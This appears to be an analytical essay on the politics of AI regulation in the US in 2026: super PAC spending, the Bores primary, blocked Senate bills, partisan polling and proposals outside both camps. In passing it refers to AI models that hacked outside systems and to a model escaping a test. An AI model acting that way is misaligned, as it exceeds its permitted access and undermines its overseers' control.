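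Voters would have learned little about this dispute from the advertisements. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future's Democratic arm praised a Utah candidate because he "fought back against MAGA", while another AI super PAC advertisement praised a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". A win on either message would be little evidence that voters had endorsed a position on AI.

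### The New York primary

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, had co-written the RAISE Act and was seeking his party's nomination for a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan. The network spent just over $8 million against him. He lost the primary on 23 June 2026 to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote.

AI super PACs supporting Bores far outspent Leading the Future, which opposed him, though reports differ on how much they spent. Fortune (2026) gives $19 million for all the super PACs that supported him for his position on AI safety. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, gives about $15 million for Public First alone. Sledge's figure of $21.3 million combines the two networks' spending for and against him, which implies that Public First spent about $13 million.

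Leading the Future spent $8 million against a candidate who lost, but this probably didn't change how Manhattan's representative would vote on AI. The winner, Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, and he later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. In his victory speech he told the companies behind both networks, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

John O'Farrell, the first general partner Andreessen Horowitz hired, argues that Leading the Future had another purpose, which was to intimidate other legislators. His article, *We Can't Let My Former V.C. Colleagues Buy Off Our Democracy* (O'Farrell, 2026), appeared in The New York Times twelve days before the primary. He notes that the group's advertisements against Bores hardly mentioned AI. One attacked him over claims, which Bores called false, that he had made his money building technology for the immigration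 authorities.

O'Farrell also opposes Public First's spending in defence of Bores. He understands the motive, but calls huge political spending "toxic to our democracy" whichever side pays. He argues that it distorts elections and does nothing to inform the people who will write AI policy. He would rather the companies paid for university courses on AI for politicians and the public, experiments in public services, and research on how to share the economic gains.

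One defence of Public First's spending is that, without it, legislators would face only the other side's threats. danieleth's blog post *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape* makes a version of this case, arguing that a politician who might once have feared crossing the technology industry can now find support for regulating it. The argument is reasonable, but the result in New York weakens it. Bores lost even though more than twice as much outside AI money was spent for him as against him. A cautious legislator might conclude that it is safest to avoid the subject.

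No one has shown how many legislators drew that conclusion, and election results would not reveal it. A researcher could ask sponsors of state AI legislation whether they withdrew or softened their bills after Leading the Future announced its campaign against Bores.

### What the published totals count

Estimates of AI money in the 2026 elections range from about $50 million to $250 million, mostly because they count different things. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) uses the largest figure, which includes cryptocurrency. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) and *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (Axios, 2026) report figures that include money committees had raised but not necessarily spent.

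| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| More than $140 million | Money that Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised by April 2026 | Axios |
| $107 million | Money that all AI-focused committees had raised by mid-August | Jenkins |
| $50.7 million | Spending by the two main networks, in primaries only | Sledge |
| $72.3 million | Spending for or against federal candidates by AI-focused super PACs, up to 6 November | Gage |
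| $79 million | The same kind of spending by another tracker's count, across 68 House and Senate seats | Stan |
| $250 million | Spending by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together | White |

White attributes $170 million of her total to cryptocurrency, which leaves about $80 million for AI. That agrees with Stan's figure, which comes from White's tracker. Gage's figure is a little lower, probably because the tracker she used includes different committees.

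Which camp is ahead depends on whether one counts money raised or money spent. In July, Axios found that the safety groups had raised far less than the industry. Yet by Gage's count, they and the AI populists spent $44.4 million on the elections, while the accelerationists spent $27.9 million. Leading the Future kept or never received much of the money it had announced. Its spending and its remaining cash of just over $20 million total about $50 million, roughly $90 million less than it announced in April. Unfulfilled pledges, running costs and spending outside federal races may account for the difference.

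There is similar confusion about how much money went to close races. White found that nearly three-quarters of AI and cryptocurrency money went to competitive contests. Sledge found that, by late October, 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. White's figure includes cryptocurrency's very large spending on the Ohio Senate race, while Sledge's excludes the primaries, where the AI networks had spent most heavily.

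### The general election

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November, according to Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*. Leading the Future had spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. By Gage's count it entered three competitive races and lost them all:

- In South Carolina it backed Darline Graham for the Senate. Annie Andrews, the Democrat who beat her, had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Counts of the network's spending on Graham run from $3.2 million to $4.8 million.
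- In Montana's first district its Republican arm spent about $590,000 on Aaron Flint.
- In North Carolina's first district it backed Laurie Buckhout. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, places that money, $509,000, in her primary, which she won, and so calls the result mixed.

The count of three also leaves out Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat whose victory Gage lists separately from the network's safe seats. If his race was competitive, Leading the Future won one of four competitive races.

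Gage names nine candidates whom Public First supported. All four Democrats won, but only one of the five Republicans did, Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. One of the Democrats, Scott Wiener, will take his interest in AI regulation from Sacramento to Washington, though his San Francisco seat was safe for his party. In Colorado's competitive eighth district, the network spent $600,000 against the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans, who lost to Manny Rutinel.

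The AI populists did best. Their two super PACs, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, targeted ten politicians, and all ten lost. Jon Husted, the Republican senator from Ohio, was the only one both groups targeted.

White's first tally, published the morning after the election, covered twelve competitive races. The side with AI or cryptocurrency money lost nine of them, and the groups spent $74.7 million on the losing side. But more than $64 million of that was cryptocurrency money spent on Husted's race in Ohio. Without it, the total falls to about $11 million. The tally also combines accelerationist and safety money, so readers cannot tell from it which AI camp did better.

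### Why a win rate proves little

A committee can have a high win rate without changing any votes. If it supports 90 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning and ten who each have a 50% chance, it should expect about 93 of the 100 to win even if its advertisements have no effect.

Fairshake shows how this works in practice. It claimed success in 86 of 93 races, or 92%. White separated the races by how close they were, and found that Fairshake had won all 74 in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future could have boasted in the same way last summer, when 25 of the 28 candidates it backed had won their primaries. (Even the label "competitive" needs a date. White's tracker, Citation Needed, takes its ratings from the Cook Political Report in late October and does not update them afterwards.)

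A bad record can also be misleading. If each of Leading the Future's three close races had been an independent coin toss, it would have had a one in eight chance of losing all three. Campaign money also tends to go to candidates who are already in trouble, as a Republican who needs several million dollars to hold a Senate seat in South Carolina probably is.

The races weren't independent either. Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans, and nine of the populists' ten targets were Republicans. Gage herself warns that it is hard to separate the effect of the money from that of the Democratic wave. But the wave doesn't readily explain why the tenth target, the California Democrat Jimmy Gomez, lost.

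The closest thing to a controlled comparison is Public First, a network that supported candidates of both parties for much the same reason. Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost, which suggests that party mattered much more than AI money. A proper test would compare each supported candidate's vote share with that of similar candidates in the same party who received no AI money.

Local ballot measures are better evidence of voters' views than candidate elections because they ask about a single issue. Voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 measures across ten states. These places may have held votes because opposition was already strong there, and a person can object to a data centre's effect on electricity bills without having any view on catastrophic risk. Still, these results were a much clearer defeat for accelerationists than any of their candidates' losses.

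### One senator's objection

Congress had meanwhile passed no general law on frontier AI. In mid-September 2026, after several companies' models had hacked outside systems, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, described three bills then in the news. Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wanted an emergency "kill switch" for AI, Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and the Republican Josh Hawley had a safety bill. Senators expected none of them to advance. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their joint bill.

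On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, which allows a bill to pass without a recorded vote unless a senator objects. Senators generally use this procedure for uncontroversial business, but a sponsor can also use it to make an opponent object in public. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) gives the bill's name as the AI Emergency Button Act. *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul* (Touchberry, 2026) reports that Rand Paul, a Republican like Kennedy, blocked it.

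Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, made the same kind of request on 29 September for a more detailed bill. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, gives its title as the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), it would have:

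- created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls;
- required developers of frontier models to have safety plans, and to give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release;
- required them to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

The bill would have made the 45 days compulsory, whereas President Trump's June order asks developers to volunteer up to 30 days. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, asked whether companies approaching "the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves at the expense of their share price.

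Ted Cruz objected that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and he warned against legislating in haste while the United States was competing with China. But he said that he shared concerns about safety and was working on his own bill about catastrophic risk with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

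That alternative was not close to passing. On the morning of Cruz's objection, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that his talks with Klobuchar had stopped and that his committee would not act before the election. Cruz said this frustrated him. Supporters of Warner's bill could fairly complain that Cruz had blocked a written proposal in favour of one the negotiators had not agreed on.

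The White House accord, signed the same day, played a visible but limited part in this. When reporters asked House Speaker Mike Johnson about legislation, he praised the companies' principles. Critics expect voluntary commitments to displace laws in this way. But Cruz's reported reasons for blocking Warner did not include the accord.

Each blocked request shows that at least one senator objected, but not how a majority would have voted. The two requests do confirm that Republicans are split over AI. Kennedy and Paul disagreed over whether to have an emergency switch at all. On the day Cruz blocked Warner's request, Hawley called in The Washington Post for compulsory testing before release, which put him closer to Warner than to Cruz, a fellow Republican. Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, describes lawmakers as "all over the map" even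 within their own parties, although Democrats generally want stricter rules.

The super PACs are also inconsistent. Leading the Future, which exists to resist regulation, spent $200,000 in an uncompetitive race supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, one of the stricter proposals in Congress. The group may have cared more about gaining allies than about opposing the bill.

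### Three proposals in December

By early December members of Congress had put forward three larger proposals, which Transformer reviewed in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models, and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how much they would require of developers:

- The FRONTIER Act comes from Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In its revised form it sets no binding federal safety standards.
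- The MONITOR Act comes from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat. A developer would need the government's approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow, although most of the measures would take 18 months to start.

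Schiff's bill would amount to a licensing requirement. In 2023, Andreessen accused large companies of wanting one, an accusation that could be tested by checking whether they lobby for the bill.

All three proposals include a powerful regulator in the Commerce Department, which is what Cruz disliked in Warner's bill. None would override stronger state laws, although Cruz and Leading the Future want a federal law to do so above all. Public First has more room to compromise, since it says it objects to freezing state laws "without adequate federal safeguards". A bill that combined strict federal rules with preemption might therefore divide the safety camp between those who would accept the exchange and those who would not trust Congress to keep the federal rules strict.

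The proposals will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control the agenda, but most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a president's veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Trump remained opposed to regulation. Sponsors will need many Republican votes. Hawley may offer his without asking for preemption, but Cruz has made clear that he wants something done about the state laws in return.

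## Whether polarisation helps or harms good regulation

Whether polarisation helps or harms good regulation depends on what counts as good regulation. Both camps should be able to accept three conditions. A good rule addresses a harm that is real or likely enough to be worth preventing. Its costs are in proportion to that harm. It survives a change of government, so that companies can plan around it and the public doesn't lose its protection at the next election.

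On his first day back in office, President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI. Laws are harder to undo, but courts can strike them down. Rinehart (2024), in *The Four Fault Lines in AI Policy*, complained that safety advocates paid too little attention to this risk. Of the dozen or so he had met, only one knew of the free-speech problems that he thinks all AI regulation faces. He expected California's SB 1047 to fail in court, but Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, so it was never tested there.

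People disagree more about proportionate cost. Rinehart cites Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who showed in 1974 that caution has a value of its own because it keeps options open, and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, who pointed out twenty years later that waiting also has a downside. Rinehart concludes that society should press on with AI, and would accept even large existential risks if AI reduced mortality. Few in the safety camp would accept that exchange. But the same economics applies to passing laws. A legislature that waits learns more about which harms are real, but fails to prevent some of them in the meantime.

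"Polarisation" can mean that people disagree more sharply, or that they divide along party lines. Negative polarisation is a narrower term for when people take a position more because the opposing camp rejects it than on its merits. A senator who opposes compulsory audits because Anthropic likes them is negatively polarised, while one who opposes them because she thinks auditors will miss the dangers simply disagrees with their supporters. Negative polarisation is hard to measure because both senators would vote the same way.

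### The case that it does harm

Dean Ball, lead author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thinks negative polarisation has made compromise impossible. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Turning a Blind Eye* (2025), he adds that it narrows people's attention. Safety advocates were obsessing about accelationist super PACs, while accelerationists worried about California's SB 53, a law he considers mostly harmless and in many ways good. Meanwhile, he wrote, "the protectors of the status quo" carried on, and the people who knew most about AI policy missed much of what was happening.

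The introduction to a reprint of Ball's essay describes its subject as a string of underreported AI laws that could throttle innovation. Ball is therefore worried about too much regulation, but a loophole that favours a large company could go unnoticed in the same way. His claim about attention is an observation that a researcher could test by comparing how much each camp wrote about SB 53 with how much it wrote about other AI laws from the same year. The super PACs spent heavily on the New York primary over one candidate's part in one state law, which suggests a narrow focus.

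Leicht, in *Failing the Future*, written in the spring of 2026, warns accelerationists that blocking modest rules now will bring them worse ones later. He gives three reasons:

- People who deny that a rule is necessary can't also propose a better one. When an accident or a dramatic poll forces politicians to act, they will use drafts that other people wrote.
- Without minimal rules, the least careful companies will cause harms that turn the public against the whole industry. Leicht reckons that widely available models match the best ones after about nine months, so dangerous abilities soon spread.
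- Moderates in the 2028 presidential primaries will need a record on AI to defend against populists on the left and right. If nothing has passed, they won't have one.

He thinks duelling super PACs make this worse by turning many separate questions into "a binary for-or-against". He would like accelerationists to help pass a law in 2027 that includes at least some outside oversight of AI companies and some help for workers.

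California's experience goes against Leicht's prediction, since the opponents of SB 1047 stopped it and got a milder law a year later. Events in Congress fit the prediction better. A Republican blocked Senator Warner's bill in September 2026, and by December a stricter proposal would have required the government's approval before release. But there had been an election in between. "Worse" is also the accelerationists' judgment, since someone who wants licensing would call that proposal an improvement. Leicht's point about timing should worry both camps, because legislators who write a law in the weeks after a disaster have little time to work out what it will cost or whether it would have prevented the disaster.

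A quarrel among people who want regulation can also help those who don't. Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, argue that the safety camp and the critics of AI's present harms attack each other while companies lobby against both. Arnold and Toner propose measures that each group could support for its own reasons:

- more expertise in government, and better scientific methods for testing AI;
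- independent auditors, with an official body to oversee them as one oversees the auditors of public companies;
- a public register of AI incidents, and compulsory disclosure by developers;
- clear rules on who pays when AI does damage.

An incident register, for example, could record both a biased hiring tool and a model that escaped from a test.

States have since enacted several measures of this kind, including disclosure, incident reporting and outside audits, while the quarrel has continued. In November 2026 the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, which is critical of AI, complained in the notes to its episode *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026) that leading Democrats were growing closer to the technology industry and to "'AI safety' grifters". So these laws did not depend on the two groups making peace. The quarrel probably explains little of the failure in Congress either, since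 the president opposed regulation and individual Republicans blocked bills. It may matter more for measures that need sustained pressure, such as official oversight of auditors. The large developers now plan to certify auditors through a body of their own.

### The case that it does good

Conflict gives each side a reason to investigate the other. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, September 2026) argued that industry insiders and political groups were promoting online attacks on people who warn about AI. The attackers had accused those people of running a paid influence campaign. Johnston takes a side, but concedes that well-funded groups are also spreading the warnings and deserve scepticism. A reader who follows both sides will learn more about their funding than either side would disclose voluntarily.

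This only helps people who have time to read both. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) criticised the factions for usually presenting their own views without acknowledging alternatives, and warned that lawmakers who overlooked the interests behind the arguments could miss their real consequences. But lawmakers can't judge whether an argument is right just by knowing who paid for it, since an accelerationist donor may profit from the defeat of a bill that really is badly written.

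Open conflict can also give voters a choice. The local votes on data centres did this well, but the 2026 elections did it poorly because many of the advertisements bought with AI money were about other issues.

A third benefit is that conflict shows what each side wants done, and so distinguishes groups whose aims differ. A legislator who saw AI laboratory executives and their harshest critics sign the same statement on extinction in 2023 might have concluded that they all wanted the same law. The executives did not sign the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence, which showed that they did not all want the same thing.

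SB 53 is the best example of an open fight producing a decent law. The dispute over SB 1047 caused a year's delay, but legislators learned from it which provisions had the strongest opposition, and even Ball praised SB 53.

### Quiet politics

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper offers a more general reason to welcome open conflict. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), he compared how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan regulated hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another whose managers oppose the sale. He found that managers usually got the rules they wanted, whichever party governed.

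Culpepper's explanation is that few voters were paying attention. Politicians gain little by mastering a technical subject that few voters ask about. Business can then rely on its lobbyists, on politicians' deference to its expertise, and on its seats in the informal groups that draft many of the rules. Once voters start to care, as they did about executive pay, politicians have a reason to defy business, and its expertise counts for less. Business influence should therefore be strongest where public attention is low and the rules are informal.

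Pledges negotiated in private meet both conditions. For example, a working group of investors, AI companies and others drafted the investor pledge before most people had heard of it. Culpepper's theory implies that such pledges will contain little that their drafters don't already do, and no penalties. The 2023 White House commitments seem to match both predictions, and the investor pledge matches at least the second.

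The theory also implies that companies will have to concede more as attention grows. That would explain why Musk and Zuckerberg resisted a mild order in May 2026 but accepted outside audits once the hacking incidents had been widely reported. It would also explain why the ban on state AI laws passed the House inside a large budget bill but failed in the Senate after it became a public dispute.

The 2026 White House accord was front-page news, yet the companies helped to draft it and it has no penalties. Public attention gives politicians a reason to act against business, but a president who dislikes regulation can satisfy some of the demand for action with a ceremony. Policymaking that gets little public attention can also produce sensible rules. For instance, engineers working out how to measure a model's hacking ability probably do better work without publicity.

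Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, suggest that subjects the public notices may be harder for special interests to capture but more prone to partisan conflict. They take this from earlier research and don't test it. If it is right, publicity that weakens the companies may also divide the parties. A loud fight over one bill can draw attention away from others, as Ball complains. The laws he says are neglected are examples of quiet politics, although he fears that regulators, not companies, will benefit.

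Much of the case for open conflict therefore rests on the value of public attention, and people can pay attention to a subject without dividing over it by party. Polls give some idea of whether American voters have divided over AI.

### What voters in each party want

In late September, AP-NORC asked 2,140 adults whether AI development in the United States was too fast, too slow or about right; 64% chose "too fast" and 8% "too slow" (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). In May, Fox News (2026) asked voters about their priorities in regulating AI and whether the United States should coordinate with other countries or act independently. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules, asked about a "formal review process for the most advanced AI models" before wide release, according to the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* The polling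 firm Verasight asked who should be primarily responsible for the safety of AI.

| View | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | AP-NORC |
| Protecting the public interest should be the priority | 83% | 77% | Fox News |
| The US should coordinate with other countries | about 60% | about 40% | Fox News |
| The government should formally review the most advanced models before wide release | 76% | 64% | Star-Telegram |
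| Companies should be primarily responsible for AI safety | 41% | 43% | Verasight |

On three of the five questions, majorities of both parties gave the same answer. The clear split is over foreign policy, where the parties disagreed long before AI. AP-NORC found a similar pattern when it asked how important various goals should be for the government. About eight in ten adults rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers, with little difference between the parties. Democrats gave more weight to limiting environmental harm, and Republicans to competing with countries such as China.

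Other surveys have also found broad support for regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* found that 65% of adults thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents. The centre surveyed 1,330 people in February and March 2026, according to its topline report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws on responses from almost 6,200 people, many of them in five Republican states, and found that most supported robust measures. The institute is conservative, so it had no obvious reason to favour Democratic policy, but it does support regulating AI.

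These answers don't amount to support for any particular bill. It is easy to tell a pollster that you want more regulation, and none of the questions above mentioned its drawbacks. Small changes in wording can also affect the answers a great deal. In Verasight's poll, 43% of all respondents gave companies the main responsibility for safety, 28% the government and 26% an independent body. Yet *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a cross-national study, found that people strongly support regulation and tend to prefer public authority to private self-regulation. Both findings may be right, since a person can hold a carmaker responsible for its brakes and still want the state to inspect them. But a company could cite the first finding in favour of voluntary commitments, and a campaigner could cite the second against them.

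### Signs that the parties are moving apart

Voters' views of AI seem to depend partly on who holds power. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (February 2026) reported that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. Democrats generally want more regulation, so their doubt was most likely because a Republican was running the government.

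Jones (2024) provides a longer record in *Support for AI Development*. Since April 2024 he has asked eleven Americans a day how far they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence". In an update covering 8,551 people up to the end of May 2026, average support on a scale from −3 to +3 fell from 0.99 in the first thirty days to 0.46 in the last thirty, which is still mildly favourable. Republicans have been more supportive than Democrats since December 2024, the month after Trump's election. Democrats were the more supportive party in a 2018 survey that Jacobson and colleagues cite.

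Jones suggests that people support a powerful new technology more when their own party is in power. He offers this as a hypothesis, and his respondents come from an online panel that does not perfectly represent the country. If he is right, part of the 22-point gap in AP-NORC's question about pace may reflect views of the president. That would make lasting rules harder to maintain, because voters who trust a federal AI regulator only when their own party appoints its leaders will do little to protect it after their party loses an election.

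Polarisation could also deepen. *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, a study of the United States and Canada, found that in the United States, people who think technology makes workers more productive were more likely to have voted Democratic, while those who think it replaces workers were more likely to have voted Republican. This puts many Republican voters at odds with the accelerationists in their party. A politician could use these voters' fears to build support for protecting jobs, perhaps through measures that have little to do with AI. The study links the belief that technology replaces workers with support for restricting immigration, which would not make AI models safer.

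### Whether a party's endorsement changes minds

A researcher could test whether party cues change opinion on AI rules by describing the same rule to three randomly assigned groups. One group would read that Republican leaders support it, another that Democratic leaders do, and the third would read no endorsement. Any difference in support beyond chance would come from the cue. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on an AI rule.

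Some studies come close. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) told some Americans about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates and others about deceptive uses by Republicans. It also asked whether regulation should focus on safety or innovation, and whether governments should immediately stop the development and use of powerful AI. But the experiment varied which party had misbehaved, and a voter may react to a scandal differently from an endorsement. (About 41% of one group of 1,477 respondents, who liked Republicans much more than Democrats, agreed with stopping powerful AI. Support for drastic measures on the right is evidently not new.)

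Another experiment, registered as *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, ran from August to November 2026. Participants were to think about a part of their identity, such as their economic position, before dividing $100 among four organisations and giving their views on policy. The experiment may show how the framing of AI changes what people want done about it, but it doesn't test the effect of a party's endorsement either.

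Research on related subjects suggests that cues would have some effect. *Partisan self-interest is an important driver for people’s support for the regulation* tested opinion on targeted online political advertisements. Republicans who learned that their party had gained more from such advertisements in 2016 became less willing to regulate them. The effect was small, at 0.15 standard deviations, so opinions in the informed and uninformed groups still overlapped almost entirely.

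*Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking* found that people moved their opinions towards positions Trump endorsed. Republicans resisted when he took a liberal position on an issue they cared about, but caring about an issue made them more likely to follow him when he took a conservative one. It is hard to say which pattern AI fits. If Republicans see opposition to regulation as the normal conservative position, those who care most about AI should be the easiest for Trump to persuade. If they see it as a favour to large technology companies, they may resist.

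The polls suggest that Trump's influence on opinion about AI has been limited so far. He opposed slowing AI down, yet 54% of Republicans told AP-NORC in September that it was developing too fast. Only 31% of all adults approved of his handling of AI. But these figures can't show what Republicans would have thought if he had said nothing, and no experiment has tested that.

### Divided leaders and less divided voters

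Politicians are more divided over AI than their voters are, though not always by party. Politico's *Poll* (2026) reported that Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, a Republican, opposed Trump's attempt to override state AI laws, and that the administration told Utah Republicans it categorically opposed their AI safety bill. Ball told Politico that Republican voters "by and large are not buying this idea" that no regulation is best.

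State legislators were less divided a few years ago. Jacobson and colleagues surveyed 129 of them in 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022, and studied AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They found broad support in both parties, even for some kinds of regulation that might have been controversial. They explain how this can break down through four "partisan triggers":

- How people define the problem. A bill about racial bias and one about competition with China will attract different supporters.
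- The tool. Setting up a task force provokes less opposition than a binding rule.
- Who speaks for it. Academics tended to be acceptable to both parties, while civil rights groups or technology executives can put one of them off.
- The policy area. AI in policing or consumer protection leads legislators back into old arguments.

Sponsors could avoid these triggers by placing a bill in whichever area offered the least resistance, which Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping". Cooperation became harder as AI became more closely tied to issues that one party regards as its own, lobbying became better organised, and proposals became stricter.

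The evidence for early harmony has limits. Only about 2% of the legislators who received the survey answered it. The case studies cover only bills that became law, so they leave out any that party conflict killed. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) also found that Democratic local officials were already more supportive of AI regulation than Republican ones in surveys from 2022 and 2023, with no clear change in the gap between the two years.

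Still, the difference between politicians and voters helps explain why popular measures fail. A minority of senators can block a bill, and voters who disagree rarely punish them, because voters choose candidates on many issues and don't much trust the other party on AI. According to AP-NORC, 39% of adults trust neither party on AI, 23% trust the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) adds that only about half of each party's supporters think their party would do the better job.

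Division among politicians also makes rules less durable. When Congress can't agree, presidents act through executive orders, private agreements and existing powers such as export controls, all of which a successor can change quickly. A law that needed votes from both parties would be harder to pass but also harder to repeal. Polarisation does this harm even if every senator has sincere reasons for objecting. Among voters, polarisation is still mostly a future risk. Their broad agreement gives politicians in either party room to support safeguards, but it could shrink if leaders on one side made opposition to AI rules a test of loyalty.

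### A position outside both camps

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think the debate has polarised because too few people hold a position that the three consider more sensible. They chart views on two axes, by how seriously a person takes AI's potential to transform society and how seriously the person takes the bottlenecks that limit its effects, such as regulation, professional habits and slow-moving organisations.

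People who take only the potential seriously believe that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle. Kapoor and colleagues put many AI chief executives in this group, along with some of the industry's strongest critics, who focus on slowing AI's progress because they share that belief. People who take only the bottlenecks seriously want to protect existing institutions and make technology fit them. The "missing" quadrant is for people who take both seriously.

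Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. One side expects superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly, and the other replies that clinical trials take years, however fast AI discovers drugs. Kapoor and colleagues accept the reply, then ask whether regulators could make trials faster without undermining their purpose. On risk, they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to rely only on making models behave well or keeping them out of the wrong hands. They put more weight on resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They are founding a research organisation, STABL, to work on these questions.

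The position gives public institutions a larger role than accelerationism does, and relies less on slowing AI down than much of the safety camp does. It is not a compromise between them. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, had already explained why they found it hard to reach a middle ground with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast. People who disagree that deeply about how AI works in the world may not meet halfway even if the debate is presented more clearly.

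One practical objection is that organisations which redesign themselves quickly often break controls they later wish they had kept. Neely (2026), who is broadly sympathetic, notes this in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy* and answers that doing nothing isn't neutral, since the tools arrive anyway and people use them according to old habits. That is fair, but a regulator would still need to know which parts of a clinical trial are safe to shorten.

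A deeper objection concerns AI itself. The new position builds on Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, which compared AI to electricity and the internet. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that this comparison underrates how different superintelligent AI may be. The new essay partly meets the criticism by taking seriously the prospect of AI that automates AI research. But Kapoor and colleagues point out that expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced in their tests. They see a widening gap between open-ended tasks and tasks whose results are easy to check, where AI improves fast. The tests will need repeating with newer models, which they plan to do.

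Even if Kapoor and colleagues are right about bottlenecks, slow institutions may hold back AI's benefits more than its harms. A company with a new drug has to wait for trials and approval, whereas someone who uses AI to design a poison doesn't. This strengthens the case for resilience, but it also gives the safety camp a reason to want slower development while institutions catch up. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that slowing change can gain valuable time, so they are a little unfair to group critics who want to slow AI down with chief executives who ignore bottlenecks. Some of those critics want delay because they think institutions adapt slowly.

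Their explanation of polarisation also needs evidence. A shortage of people in the missing quadrant could have driven the camps apart, as they claim, or the camps could have drawn people out of it by offering money, allies and attention. STABL's work might help in either case if it produces proposals that don't require anyone to change sides. An accelerationist and a supporter of a ban on superintelligence could both back better defences against AI-assisted hacking of hospitals and power grids. They would find it harder to agree on faster drug approval, because it reopens the argument about how much risk to accept for progress.
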